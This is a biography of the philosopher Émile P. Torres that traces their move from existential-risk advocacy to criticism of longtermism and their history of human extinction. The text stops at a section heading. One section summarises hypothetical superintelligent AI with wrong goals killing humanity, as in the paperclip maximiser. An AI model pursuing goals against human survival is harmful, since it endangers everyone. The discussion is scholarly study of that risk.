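# Émile P. Torres: a professional biography, from existential-risk writer to historian of human extinction

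## Education and the route into existential-risk research

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about how human extinction could happen, how people came to think it possible, and whether it would be wrong to bring it about. Until the early 2020s they published as Phil Torres. For about a decade they promoted research on existential risk (often shortened to x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They then turned against longtermism, the ethical view behind much of that research. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes them as an "ardent apostate".

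Torres is one of the few people who have argued for existential-risk research from inside the field and then, at comparable length, against its dominant philosophy. They know the field's arguments from having made them, but like anyone who has changed their mind, they also have a reason to retell the earlier years in light of their later views. Most of the evidence about those years comes from Torres, so it matters whether an account dates from 2012, 2016 or 2023.

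### The field and the movements around it

Existential-risk research took shape as a separate field only in the early 2000s, although Mary Shelley had written a novel about the last man alive, and Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had warned in 1955 that nuclear war might end the species. The field's founding text is a 2002 essay by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four classes, with names inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into posthumans, beings enhanced far beyond present humans. A shriek is a posthuman future much narrower than it could have been, and a whimper is a posthuman future in which the things worth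 valuing are lost.

Research institutes came later. Bostrom helped found the Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge set up its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In March 2016, Torres told INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, that the field began to appear at those universities around 2001, which is a little early. At about the same time, in *Existential Risks to Humanity*, a podcast interview with Gilliland and Ivanova, they dated the field's proper founding to the philosopher John Leslie's book *The End of the World*, which came out in 1996 (the transcript gives 1986).

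Bostrom changed the emphasis of writing on extinction, according to the account Torres later gave to R.U. Sirius (2023) in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Earlier writers had mostly worried about the deaths it would cause. Some had also argued that extinction would cut off all later happiness and progress, but nobody had formalised the point and it stayed in the background. Bostrom made it central, arguing that eight billion deaths would be very bad, but that losing everything that could have come afterwards would be worse by orders of magnitude. He wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres and SJ Beard, a Cambridge researcher, later borrowed the phrase for the title of their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*.

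Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance human beings radically, for example by ending ageing, is older than the field. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. A typical claim, from Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, is that people should take charge of creating better futures through reason and technology rather than hope or pray for supernatural forces to bring them about. Bostrom was a transhumanist, and his scheme reflects this. It counts a world whose people lived on but could never become posthuman as an existential catastrophe. Torres told Sirius that existential risk was at first *defined* as anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. This is a loose paraphrase, since Bostrom's one-sentence definition refers only to "potential" and he introduces posthumanity in the four classes. But Torres is right that the two ideas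 developed together.

Effective altruism came later. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its members argue, for instance, that donors should compare charities before giving because some achieve many times more per dollar than others. Many applied the same reasoning to whole causes and concluded that work to prevent extinction does a lot of good for its cost. The movement brought the field money and recruits.

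Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. This wording is close to that of William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, as quoted by Religion News Service. The arithmetic behind longtermism's stronger forms comes from Bostrom. He argued that if there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, cutting existential risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ human lives. Multiplying these numbers (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰) gives 10³⁰ expected lives, more than Bostrom's figure. Torres has quoted the passage as an example of what is wrong with longtermism.

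Concern for people now alive is reason enough to study pandemics or nuclear winter, without any of this arithmetic. That is why Torres could later reject longtermism, the field's best-known philosophy, and keep working on extinction.

### Degrees, and a reported job with Ray Kurzweil

Torres earned a BA with honours in philosophy from the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2007 and an MS in neuroscience from Brandeis University in 2009. In 2008–09, while at Brandeis, they were also a special student in Harvard's philosophy department. Special students take courses without working towards a degree, and Torres has no degree from Harvard.

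Short biographies are often unclear about Torres's time at Harvard. In 2016 INDY Week described Torres as trained in philosophy at Maryland and Harvard. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2023), in *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, was more accurate in writing "some time at Harvard". The *Émile P. Torres* page at Data & Society, a research organisation where Torres is an affiliate, lists only the Maryland and Brandeis degrees before the doctorate.

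According to Danaylov, Torres's academic background was in the philosophy of mind and of science, not in catastrophe. Their first academic article appears to be *A Modified Conception of Mechanisms*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* in 2009. It concerns what scientists mean when they explain something by its mechanism. Stuart Glennan's theory relied on interactions among a mechanism's parts. Torres argues that it cannot account for negative causation, where an absence is the cause, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. A rival theory by Peter Machamer and colleagues treated activities as things in their own right. Torres argues that this leads to the same problem and also commits the theory's holders to an unwelcome dualism about what exists.

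Danaylov writes that Torres was previously a research assistant to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who predicts a technological "singularity", a point of explosive machine-driven change, for 2045. Team Human's *Émile P. Torres*, the page for an episode of Douglas Rushkoff's podcast, makes the same statement in nearly the same words. Both probably copy one biography that Torres supplied, so they count as a single piece of evidence, and neither gives a date for the job.

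Three biographical notes from nearer the time don't mention Kurzweil. The author note in The Humanist's *Phil Torres*, published before Torres's first print book, describes them as an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots, and as founder of the X-Risks Institute. A slightly later note, in Truthout's *Phil Torres*, adds that Torres was a contributing writer at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technology and existential risk. The introduction to Goodpods' *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019) mentions a visiting post at Cambridge. Kurzweil's absence isn't strong evidence against the claim, because author notes are short and may leave out a junior job. Still, a job with the best-known forecaster in transhumanism would have been worth mentioning. Torres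 has reported the assistantship and it probably happened, but its length and date are unknown, and Torres's standing as a former insider does not depend on it.

### From the Rapture to transhumanism

In 2016, while still an advocate of the field, Torres traced their interest in it to religion. They told INDY Week that they grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family, with a lot of background talk about the Rapture, and vividly remembered fearing that Bill Clinton was the Antichrist.

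The family's outlook was roughly dispensationalist, a doctrine Torres explained to Gilliland and Ivanova. It holds that believers will rise into the clouds to meet Jesus. Seven years of tribulation will follow, during which the Antichrist will make a peace agreement with Israel and break it halfway through. War and supernatural disasters will lead to the battle of Armageddon, after which Jesus will return and rule a paradise on Earth for a thousand years.

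After leaving the faith, Torres remained interested in eschatology, the study of religious or secular beliefs about the end of the world, and has used it ever since as the theme connecting their work. In existential-risk research, they found the same question studied with what they considered a respectable method. They explained the difference in method to Gilliland and Ivanova by describing two people on a street corner, both waving their arms and shouting that the end is near. A passer-by can't tell them apart, but one has followed the evidence to a frightening conclusion, while the other began with the conclusion and defends it against whatever research comes in. Torres considered the first person alarmed and the second an alarmist, and put existential-risk scholars with the first.

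Torres came to transhumanism less directly. They told Sirius that they encountered it in the mid-2000s and disliked it, and that their second published paper was a critique of it. They changed their mind mainly because of an argument from inevitability. On this argument, opposing transhumanism may require opposing the technologies for re-engineering people, but those technologies are coming whatever anyone does. Opposition is therefore pointless, and the sensible course is to join the transhumanists and help the project go as well as possible.

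This argument is weaker than it looks, because even if the technologies are inevitable, it follows only that somebody should try to steer them, and a critic can do that without sharing the transhumanists' hopes. It is also an odd reason to join a movement, since it doesn't require believing that the movement's goal is good. A person who joined for this reason might find it easier to leave once they stopped believing the technologies were inevitable.

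Torres has since also offered a more personal explanation, that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In the Religion News Service profile, they say that transhumanists and their allies, like religions, promise immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens". Those who die too soon can have their bodies frozen, which Torres likens to the possibility of resurrection. In *The Crapture* (Willett and Torres, 2025), an episode of the podcast they host together, Torres and the comedian Kate Willett discussed how Christianity and transhumanism might be merging into a shared end-times fantasy.

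The two explanations are compatible, since a person can have both an argument for a view and a need that the view happens to meet. But in 2016 Torres stressed that evidence separated secular forecasts of doom from religious ones, and ten years later stressed what the two have in common.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community (an online movement for better reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism), responds to the comparison between transhumanism and religion in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan writes that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and finds this natural and not especially sinister. This seems right as an answer to the charge that transhumanism is bad *because* it resembles a religion, but it doesn't address Torres's account of their own motives.

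### Writing before 2015

Torres's e-book *A Crisis of Faith: Atheism, Emerging Technologies and the Future of Humanity*, published in July 2012, is the clearest early evidence of their beliefs. IEET's *Phil Torres* (2012), an announcement on the think tank's website, includes Torres's own description of the book. Most of it is a case against theism that draws on epistemology, evolutionary biology and the study of religious texts. Torres also asked whether enhancing people's cognition would make societies more secular, and argued that religion was dangerous as well as false, because in a world with advanced genetics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, faith "greatly increases the likelihood of disaster". The combination of powerful technologies and people with apocalyptic beliefs became a main subject of Torres's existential-risk writing a few years later.

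The order of topics in Torres's book on atheism matches the route that Torres has described. *New book on atheism, transhumanism and x-risk*, a pre-publication notice on the rationalist forum LessWrong, introduces Torres mainly as a folk musician who also writes philosophy. It describes a beginner's book about atheism that covers cognitive enhancement and mind uploading in chapter 20 and existential risk in chapter 21. Existential risk is presented as one of the most important problems for people to take up after leaving religion.

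According to the same notice, Torres wrote philosophy papers under the name "Philippe Verdoux". If so, Torres's earlier work includes *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009), which argued that a person can believe in a moral imperative to pursue enhancement technologies and still think that historical progress is an illusion and that the outlook for humanity and posthumanity is poor. The article appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which IEET publishes. Goodpods lists that journal among the places where Torres had published by 2019, which is consistent with the identification but doesn't prove it.

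If Torres is Verdoux, they were at least half converted to transhumanism by December 2009. Half of the paper attacks a belief in progress that matters to many transhumanists, and the other half defends enhancement. It is unclear whether this is also the "critique" that Torres remembered as their second paper. The paper's pessimism about the future and hope for better minds resemble Torres's views in 2016, when they suggested to Gilliland and Ivanova that redesigning the architecture of the human mind might produce people less prone to delusion.

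### Posts and books

Some of the dates need care. Data & Society counts four books, presumably the three print books and *A Crisis of Faith*, and dates the latest to 2024, although Routledge published it in July 2023. It is unclear when the Case Western post ended. Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025) lists Torres as a visiting postdoctoral scholar in February 2025, and in May 2026 Religion News Service described the fellowship as recently completed. The month for the X-Risks Institute comes from *Phil Torres Establishes X-Risks Institute* (2015), on the news-summary site Live Forever Club.

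| Date | Degree, post or book |
|---|---|
| 2007 | BA with honours in philosophy, University of Maryland, College Park |
| 2008–09 | Special student in philosophy, Harvard University (no degree) |
| 2009 | MS in neuroscience, Brandeis University |
| Undated | Research assistant to Ray Kurzweil (reported) |
| July 2012 | *A Crisis of Faith* (e-book); already writing for IEET, later an affiliate scholar there |
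| October 2015 | Announces the X-Risks Institute |
| February 2016 | *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* |
| About 2016 | Contributing writer, Future of Life Institute |
| October 2017 | *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks* |
| 2019 | Visiting scholar for several months, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge |
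| 2020–23 | Doctoral study in philosophy, Leibniz University Hannover; PhD 2023 |
| July 2023 | *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* |
| 2023 to 2025 or 2026 | Visiting postdoctoral scholar, Case Western Reserve University |
| By May 2026 | Affiliate, Data & Society |

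## Existential-risk writing as Phil Torres, 2015 to 2019

By the autumn of 2015, Torres was criticizing existential-risk scholars for studying dangerous technologies closely but hardly ever asking who would use them. Most of Torres's publications over the next four years develop this criticism, and nearly all of them share the field's assumptions, including its hopes for a posthuman future.

### The X-Risks Institute

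On 30 October 2015 Torres announced a new organisation, the X-Risks Institute, in a post on the IEET website. A copy of the post on the atheist blog Debunking Christianity gives a fuller name, the X-Risks Institute (for the Study of Extremism).

Torres argued that biotechnology, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and robotics were becoming more powerful and easier to obtain. Smaller and smaller groups could therefore do more and more harm, until a single person might be able to wreck society. Torres asked readers to imagine a world in which every citizen has a doomsday machine. If people were perfectly moral, the only worry would be accidents. But people are prone to delusion, and some religious groups have believed that God commands them to bring about the end of the world. Torres called this "applied eschatology". One example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent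 sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Past groups lacked the means to carry out their beliefs, but future groups may have them, so Torres argued that the study of risk has to include religion.

Torres added that religion can also hide risks, because someone who believes scripture foretells how the world ends will not expect an asteroid or climate change to cause human extinction. John Shimkus, a Republican congressman, had dismissed the dangers of global warming by quoting God's promise to Noah that no flood would again destroy the Earth.

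The part of the argument about technology is stronger. It requires only a few people with both the means and the motive, so it doesn't matter that nearly all believers are peaceful. Torres also cited a Pew Research Center forecast that more than 60% of people in 2050 will be Christian or Muslim. This is much weaker support, because the forecast counts members of religions, few of whom want to hasten the apocalypse. In *New Atheism, Meet Existential Risk Studies*, an early 2016 essay in The Humanist, Torres granted that most believers treat the end times as "something like a 'spectator sport'", but still predicted tens of millions of adherents of "active apocalyptic ideologies" by mid-century, a figure given without a source.

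The institute seems to have been little more than a name for Torres's own work. In July 2016, in Debunking Christianity's *Urgent News Flash*, Torres called it "my fledgling organization" and promised a "Technical Report". A month later, Debunking Christianity's *The Islamic State is a Preview of Apocalyptic Terrorism this Century* described the institute's research focus as ways to mitigate "agential risks". Torres also listed the institute as their affiliation on a journal article that August, and the author note for their 2017 book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, describes them as its founding director. There is no record that the Technical Report appeared, or that the institute had funds or other staff.

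### The 50% estimate

In the announcement, Torres put the probability of "annihilation this century" at around 50% and attributed the same figure to Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. But Rees's estimate was about the survival of civilisation. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he put the odds at "no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation on earth" would survive until 2100. Tickell (2003) quoted the sentence in a review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and thought it too gloomy.

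Human extinction would end civilisation, but civilisation could collapse and leave many people alive. So if the chance of collapse is 50%, the chance of extinction is at most 50% and could be far lower. If one collapse in ten killed everybody, it would be 5%. A collapse also isn't always an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because the survivors might rebuild. Rees said in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, fifteen years after his book, that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", though he expected a bumpy century and thought people would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation.

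The mistake was easy to make, because the book's subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. The Cambridge centre's page for *Our Final Century* also includes the questions of whether civilisation will survive the century and whether the human race will. Torres gave the estimate correctly to INDY Week in 2016 but applied it to humanity in the Humanist essay.

Torres again stated Rees's estimate correctly in an article for the Future of Life Institute, reposted on Debunking Christianity in July 2016, and wrote that their own view "more or less aligns with Rees'". They compared his estimate with three others. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which compounds to 9.5% over a century. A 2008 survey at a Future of Humanity Institute conference gave a 19% chance of extinction this century, and Bostrom gave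 at least a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe before 2100. Torres then treated all four as estimates of existential catastrophe and concluded that the average person might be 50 times as likely to experience one as to die in a car crash, a conclusion that Rees's estimate can't support.

Torres reached their own figure of 50% by judgement rather than calculation. They argued that Rees might be too optimistic because he considered only known technologies, which is a reason to raise an estimate but doesn't show by how much. A lower figure would have been enough for the argument. Torres put the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 0.8%, so even the Stern Review's 9.5% would make extinction a much bigger danger than most people suppose.

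### *The End*

*The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* came out in February 2016 from Pitchstone, a publisher of books on atheism. Torres wrote it for the New Atheists and existential-risk scholars, two groups that Torres thought should be talking to each other. New Atheists such as Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens held that religion is dangerous as well as false, but paid little attention to future technology, while existential-risk scholars studied the technology and ignored religion.

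Much of the book surveys ways the world could end, from nuclear winter to hostile aliens. Torres explained some of the mechanisms to INDY Week. Natural selection limits how deadly a germ can be, because one that kills its host too fast doesn't reach the next. An engineered germ would not have this limit, and might combine the lethality of rabies with the contagiousness of the common cold. In the "gray goo" scenario, microscopic robots make copies of themselves out of whatever they touch. Torres returned to this scenario in a later piece for INDY Week, illustrating it with a water lily that doubles in size every minute. The lily covers a pond in an hour, but three-quarters of the pond is still clear two minutes before the end.

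Torres's best example of why risk scholars should know about religion comes from the Islamic calendar. The year 1400 began in 1979, when an armed group seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca and claimed that the messianic figure of the end times was among them. The year 1500 falls in about 2076. Torres told Gilliland and Ivanova that apocalyptic fervour would very likely rise in the years before it, and that a scholar who looked only at technology would miss this. A single precedent is weak evidence for a forecast, but the example shows the kind of information the field was leaving out.

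The last chapter is about remedies. Torres doubted that education would be enough and put more hope in space colonies, superintelligence and the transhumanist redesign of human minds. They told Gilliland and Ivanova that, if the redesign went well, a world full of doomsday machines would be safer with posthumans than with humans. Humanity might therefore "need to go extinct" to survive, by giving way to an enhanced successor species. Torres insisted that enhancement must be voluntary. They didn't expect anyone to stop the technologies, and in Religion Dispatches' *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes* they called moratoria "totally unfeasible".

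In the same interview, Torres said they had at first disliked transhumanism because of its "hints of religion", and that Ray Kurzweil's picture of the future was close to some Christian ideas. The 2015 announcement also mentions critics who saw transhumanism as a "techno-rapture". So Torres was already making the comparison they later used against the movement, but did not yet see it as a reason to leave.

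### Agential risk

Torres's main contribution to the field in these years was the concept of agential risk, the part of existential risk that comes from the people or groups who might use a dangerous technology, whether deliberately or by mistake. They sketched the concept in February 2016 in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* and set it out fully that August in *Agential Risks* (2016), which lists the X-Risks Institute as their affiliation. A notice from IEET (2016) illustrates the idea with the example of someone pointing a gun at your head. You want to know how powerful the gun is, but also who is holding it and why.

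Torres defined a tool as any technology an agent could use for its ends, and an agent as anything able to choose its own actions. Only the two together, an "agent-tool coupling", can cause a catastrophe. Torres called intentional harm terror and unintentional harm error. To cause extinction on purpose, an agent must be willing to die and must also want everyone else dead. This rules out most of the actors usually suspected, including North Korea and al-Qaeda, which both want to change the world and still exist afterwards.

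An engineered pathogen shows how much depends on the agent who uses it. The examples below draw on the journal article and *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres's 2016 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

| Agent | Likely relation to an engineered pathogen |
|---|---|
| Political terrorist group, such as the Irish Republican Army | Has reason to avoid one that could kill everybody, since its cause needs people and a territory |
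| State seeking power | Might use one to make other governments yield, and misjudge how far it would spread |
| Eco-anarchist like Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | Might use one to bring down the global economy, without wanting extinction |
| Ecoterrorist who wants humanity gone | Would want one that infects only humans |
| Negative utilitarian, who wants above all to minimise suffering | Might prefer self-replicating nanobots, because a pathogen could leave survivors to suffer |
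| Doomsday cult | Might release one to start the apocalypse, or by accident while preparing |
| Hobbyist biologist | Means no harm, but could let one escape |

These agents call for different precautions. Better laboratory safety would reduce the risk from the hobbyist but not from the ecoterrorist. This distinction is the most useful part of the framework, and it holds whether or not Torres was right about how common each kind of agent is.

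Torres's argument is weaker on deliberate extinction. Torres conceded in the journal article that no notable group had ever wanted both its own death and everyone else's. The argument rests on extrapolation. Torres thought, for example, that the Columbine school shooters would have pushed a doomsday button if they had had one and had hated the whole world as they hated their schoolmates. That may be true, but nobody can check it.

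Accidents can happen without any such motive, and the *Bulletin* essay calculates their risk. It assumes that 500 people out of 10 billion can each destroy the world, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of doing so by accident. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so disaster within the decade is more than 99% likely. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%, and with a chance of one in 10,000 per person, the total falls to about 5% per decade. But Torres is still right that when many people have access to such a technology, it isn't enough for each of them to be very careful.

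Torres revised the framework in 2023, in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, to sort agents by their goal (mass death, the end of civilisation, a global war or extinction) as well as by motive. They also proposed combining it with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Torres writes there that they first proposed agential risk in 2018, but they had done so in 2016.

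### *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*

*Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, Torres's second print book, is a textbook for students and new scholars, published in October 2017 with a foreword by Rees. Its catalogue description calls it the first scholarly survey of existential risks. The book covers natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, then climate change, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and strategies for reducing the risks. Torres argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among humanity's highest moral priorities. They devote much of the book to agential risk and recommend that risk scholars learn the history of religious eschatology.

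The journal *Futures* published a warm review, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (Umbrello, 2018). Umbrello called the book's treatment of agents and tools "a bold scholarly achievement" and praised the plain, active prose. His one specific criticism was that "posthuman" means different things to transhumanists and to posthumanist critics of humanism, though he admitted that Torres used it only in the transhumanist sense. He did not test the book's probabilities or its moral argument. He also worked at IEET, where Torres was an affiliate scholar, so his praise is weak evidence of how outsiders saw the book.

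A special issue of the journal *Foresight* is better evidence of Torres's standing. It resulted from a two-month research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 2017. In *Guest editorial*, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) introduced ten peer-reviewed papers and placed a survey by Torres first.

### Superintelligence as threat and rescuer

That survey, *Facing disaster* (2018), names three "Great Challenges": environmental degradation, the spread of destructive power through new technologies, and algorithms that outdo humans in every cognitive domain but have the wrong values. Torres had taken artificial intelligence seriously for years. In *Agential Risks* they agreed with the many experts who considered superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival. Torres classed it as an agent because it would pursue goals of its own.

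Torres gave the standard reasons to fear superintelligent machines. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving one's goals, can serve almost any goal, an idea Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could use human bodies as raw material without hating anyone. A kinder goal, such as ending human sadness, could turn out as badly, because the quickest way to achieve it is to kill everyone. Speed adds to the danger, since a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds.

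Torres added their own argument that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by mistake. Torres reasoned that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they caused climate change and mass extinction, so greater intelligence doesn't seem to prevent errors. This is unconvincing as it stands, because humans also have far more power than other animals, and their errors may do more damage only for that reason. Four months later, in the *Bulletin* essay, Torres cited studies linking higher general intelligence with fewer accidents and suggested cognitive enhancement as a way to reduce error. Both claims could be true, since one is about species and the other about individual people, but the second suggests that smarter minds would be safer, which the first casts doubt on.

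In the *Bulletin* essay, Torres also warned that the field had a "hardware bias", paying so much attention to machines that it overlooked dangerous humans. Yet in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), Torres concluded that the only plausible protection from such people was a "supersingleton", a world government run by a friendly superintelligence. They argued that new technologies were giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars wanted states to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres argued that the same technologies were weakening states' ability to enforce the law at all. Torres's conclusion gave a new reason to work on the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than humans benefits them.

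The proposal follows from the 2015 premises. If anyone may soon be able to destroy the world, nobody can halt the technology, and states can't police everyone, few options remain. The proposal also carries the risk Torres described in 2016, because one mistake by such a ruler could be fatal. The show notes for a 2019 interview on Goodpods include the questions of why anyone would advocate "something so fantastical" and whether giving up the technology would be any less fantastical.

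### Three affiliations

Torres's longest connection was with the think tank IEET. According to the notes to the interview by Gilliland and Ivanova, it had lasted nearly ten years by 2016, and IEET's *Doomsday Dread* (2016) lists Torres as an affiliate scholar that October. Torres wrote essays for IEET's website and first presented the concept of agential risk in full in *Agential Risks*, which appeared in IEET's own journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

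In 2016, Torres was a contributing writer at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had received a large donation from Elon Musk. Torres wrote articles for the public, including the one comparing extinction with car crashes. Their connection with the institute later ended.

Torres's third affiliation was with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees had co-founded. They spent several months there in 2019 as a visiting scholar, and during the visit gave the interview about surveillance and government by superintelligence. In their later history of the field, Beard and Torres describe its first wave as "explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian", which also fits much of what Torres had written by 2019.

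## The Hannover doctorate and the history and ethics of extinction

In 2020, Torres began a doctorate in philosophy at Leibniz University Hannover. Torres wanted to know how people had come to think human extinction possible and why it would be bad, whereas existential-risk scholars had mostly asked how it might happen and how to prevent it.

An author profile dates Torres's doctorate to 2020–23. The dissertation became *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*, a book of more than 500 pages that Routledge published on 14 July 2023. Its copyright date is 2024, and later biographies such as The Nation's *Émile Torres* (2026) give that year.

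### The post at Case Western

After Hannover, Torres took a postdoctoral position at Case Western Reserve University's Inamori Center, an ethics center in Cleveland. Torres arrived in November 2023, according to the center's 2023–24 annual report. Besides teaching, Torres worked on the ethics of engineering projects, including artificial blood for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, robotics for the Office of Naval Research, and quantum computing with the Cleveland Clinic.

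The post lasted until at least mid-2025 and had most likely ended by May 2026, though sources disagree. Case Western Reserve University lists Torres among the centre's affiliates for 2023–2024 only. That entry is probably out of date, because the 2023–24 report says Torres would continue through the next academic year, and the Inamori Center's 2024–25 report still describes them as its postdoctoral scholar "since 2023". An author note in a medical-ethics journal gives the same post in August 2025. Data & Society's page still called the post current in May 2026, but Religion News Service described it that month as recently completed, and The Nation's July 2026 biography omits it.

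### How extinction became thinkable

*Human Extinction* begins with the Presocratic philosophers of ancient Greece, and in one sense the idea is that old, but the thought that humanity could disappear completely and forever through the ordinary workings of nature is recent. Earlier cultures also imagined the destruction of humankind, but according to Beard and Torres's history of the field, their stories end with humanity surviving on Earth, in an afterlife or through an endless cycle of rebirth. In the Mesopotamian flood myth, for example, two people live.

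In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) writes that two beliefs made human extinction seem impossible. One was the Great Chain of Being, which held that the world contained a complete series of kinds of thing. This completeness reflected God's perfection, so no species could die out. The other was Christianity, in which the end of the world is the start of eternal life for believers. In the early 1800s, the French zoologist Georges Cuvier and others discredited the first belief. Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which no longer existed. Christianity then began to lose influence among the educated classes.

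Beard and Torres add two further obstacles. Until Darwin, most scholars thought humans stood apart from the rest of nature, so they didn't take the extinction of mammoths as evidence that humans could die out too. And until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on hardly any "kill mechanism" that could kill the whole species. The second obstacle matters a lot because a person can stop believing that God protects humanity and still see no way for everyone to die.

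Torres calls the prevailing attitude of a period its existential mood. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) defines it as a public mood that arises from shared answers to questions about whether extinction is possible, how likely and near it is, whether it is inevitable in the long run, and what could cause it. The book has a chapter for each of five moods. The dates and discoveries below follow Beard and Torres's account of the same history.

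| Chapter in *Human Extinction* | Period | Trigger | Prevailing attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of "The End" | Antiquity to the early 1850s | Belief in the Great Chain and in Christian salvation | Humanity is indestructible |
| 'Till Entropy Death Do Us Part | From the early 1850s | The second law of thermodynamics | The sun will burn out and life will end, but not soon |
| The Invention of Omnicide | From 1945 | Nuclear weapons, then fears about fallout and pollution | Humanity could destroy itself within a lifetime |
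| Nature Wants to Kill Us | From the 1980s | Evidence that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs (hypothesis 1980, crater 1990) | Nature could do it too |
| The Perfection of Evil | From about 2000 | Artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology | The worst dangers may still be coming |

The fourth mood is the most surprising because a scientific doctrine, rather than a religious one, had hidden a real danger. From at least the 1850s, geologists held that global catastrophes do not happen and that apparent mass extinctions are only gaps in the fossil record. Evidence for an asteroid impact overturned this doctrine within about ten years.

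The first boundary is harder to defend. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's novel about a last man appeared in 1805, Byron's poem "Darkness" in 1816 and Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* in 1826, all well before anyone had formulated the second law of thermodynamics. Torres can reply that a mood belongs to a whole society and that a few Romantic writers were exceptions. But then the claim is about what most people believed, for which novels and scientific papers are only indirect evidence.

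Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020) covers much of the same history as Torres's book but puts the turning point earlier, in the Enlightenment. In Moynihan's account, people had assumed that the universe was full of minds and value, so nothing irreplaceable would be lost if humans died out. They began to fear extinction once they gave up that assumption. Torres puts more weight on Christianity and on particular physical discoveries, most of them after 1850. Both could be right if Moynihan is dating when some thinkers first grasped the idea and Torres is dating when it became widely credible. At least one journal review, by Sweet (2024), discusses the historical side of Torres's book.

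### Three waves of research

Existential-risk research began during the fifth mood. Beard and Torres trace its history up to 2020 and divide it into three waves, which differ in their definitions, values, methods and ways of classifying risks.

The first wave, from Bostrom's 2002 essay onwards, combined transhumanism with a form of utilitarianism on which an act is right if it increases the total well-being in the universe. On this view, creating more happy people is as good a way to raise the total as making existing people happier. Bostrom estimated that the galaxies around our own contain 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ people per century, or 10³⁸ with simulated minds. Beard and Torres point out that the technologies that would bring about such a future, such as gene editing and advanced AI, are also among those most likely to destroy humanity, so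 first-wave thinkers needed a discipline to study how to develop them safely.

Scholars of this wave sorted risks by cause. They traced chains, such as from nuclear war to firestorms to soot in the stratosphere to famine, and looked for a link to break. Beard and Torres object that this approach works only when a few simple chains lead to disaster.

The second wave grew with effective altruism after 2009 and took its values from longtermism. The third came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its members study how global systems fail and are less interested in ethics. The waves overlap, and many scholars have belonged to more than one.

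In the chapter, Beard and Torres treat the three approaches as complementary and hope the field will stay together. By the time it appeared in 2024, Torres's other writing about longtermism was far less conciliatory. The chapter also revises one of Torres's earlier positions. Beard and Torres judge Rees's figure of 50%, which Torres more or less shared in 2016, to be "of little scientific or academic value", though useful for attracting attention.

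### Existential ethics

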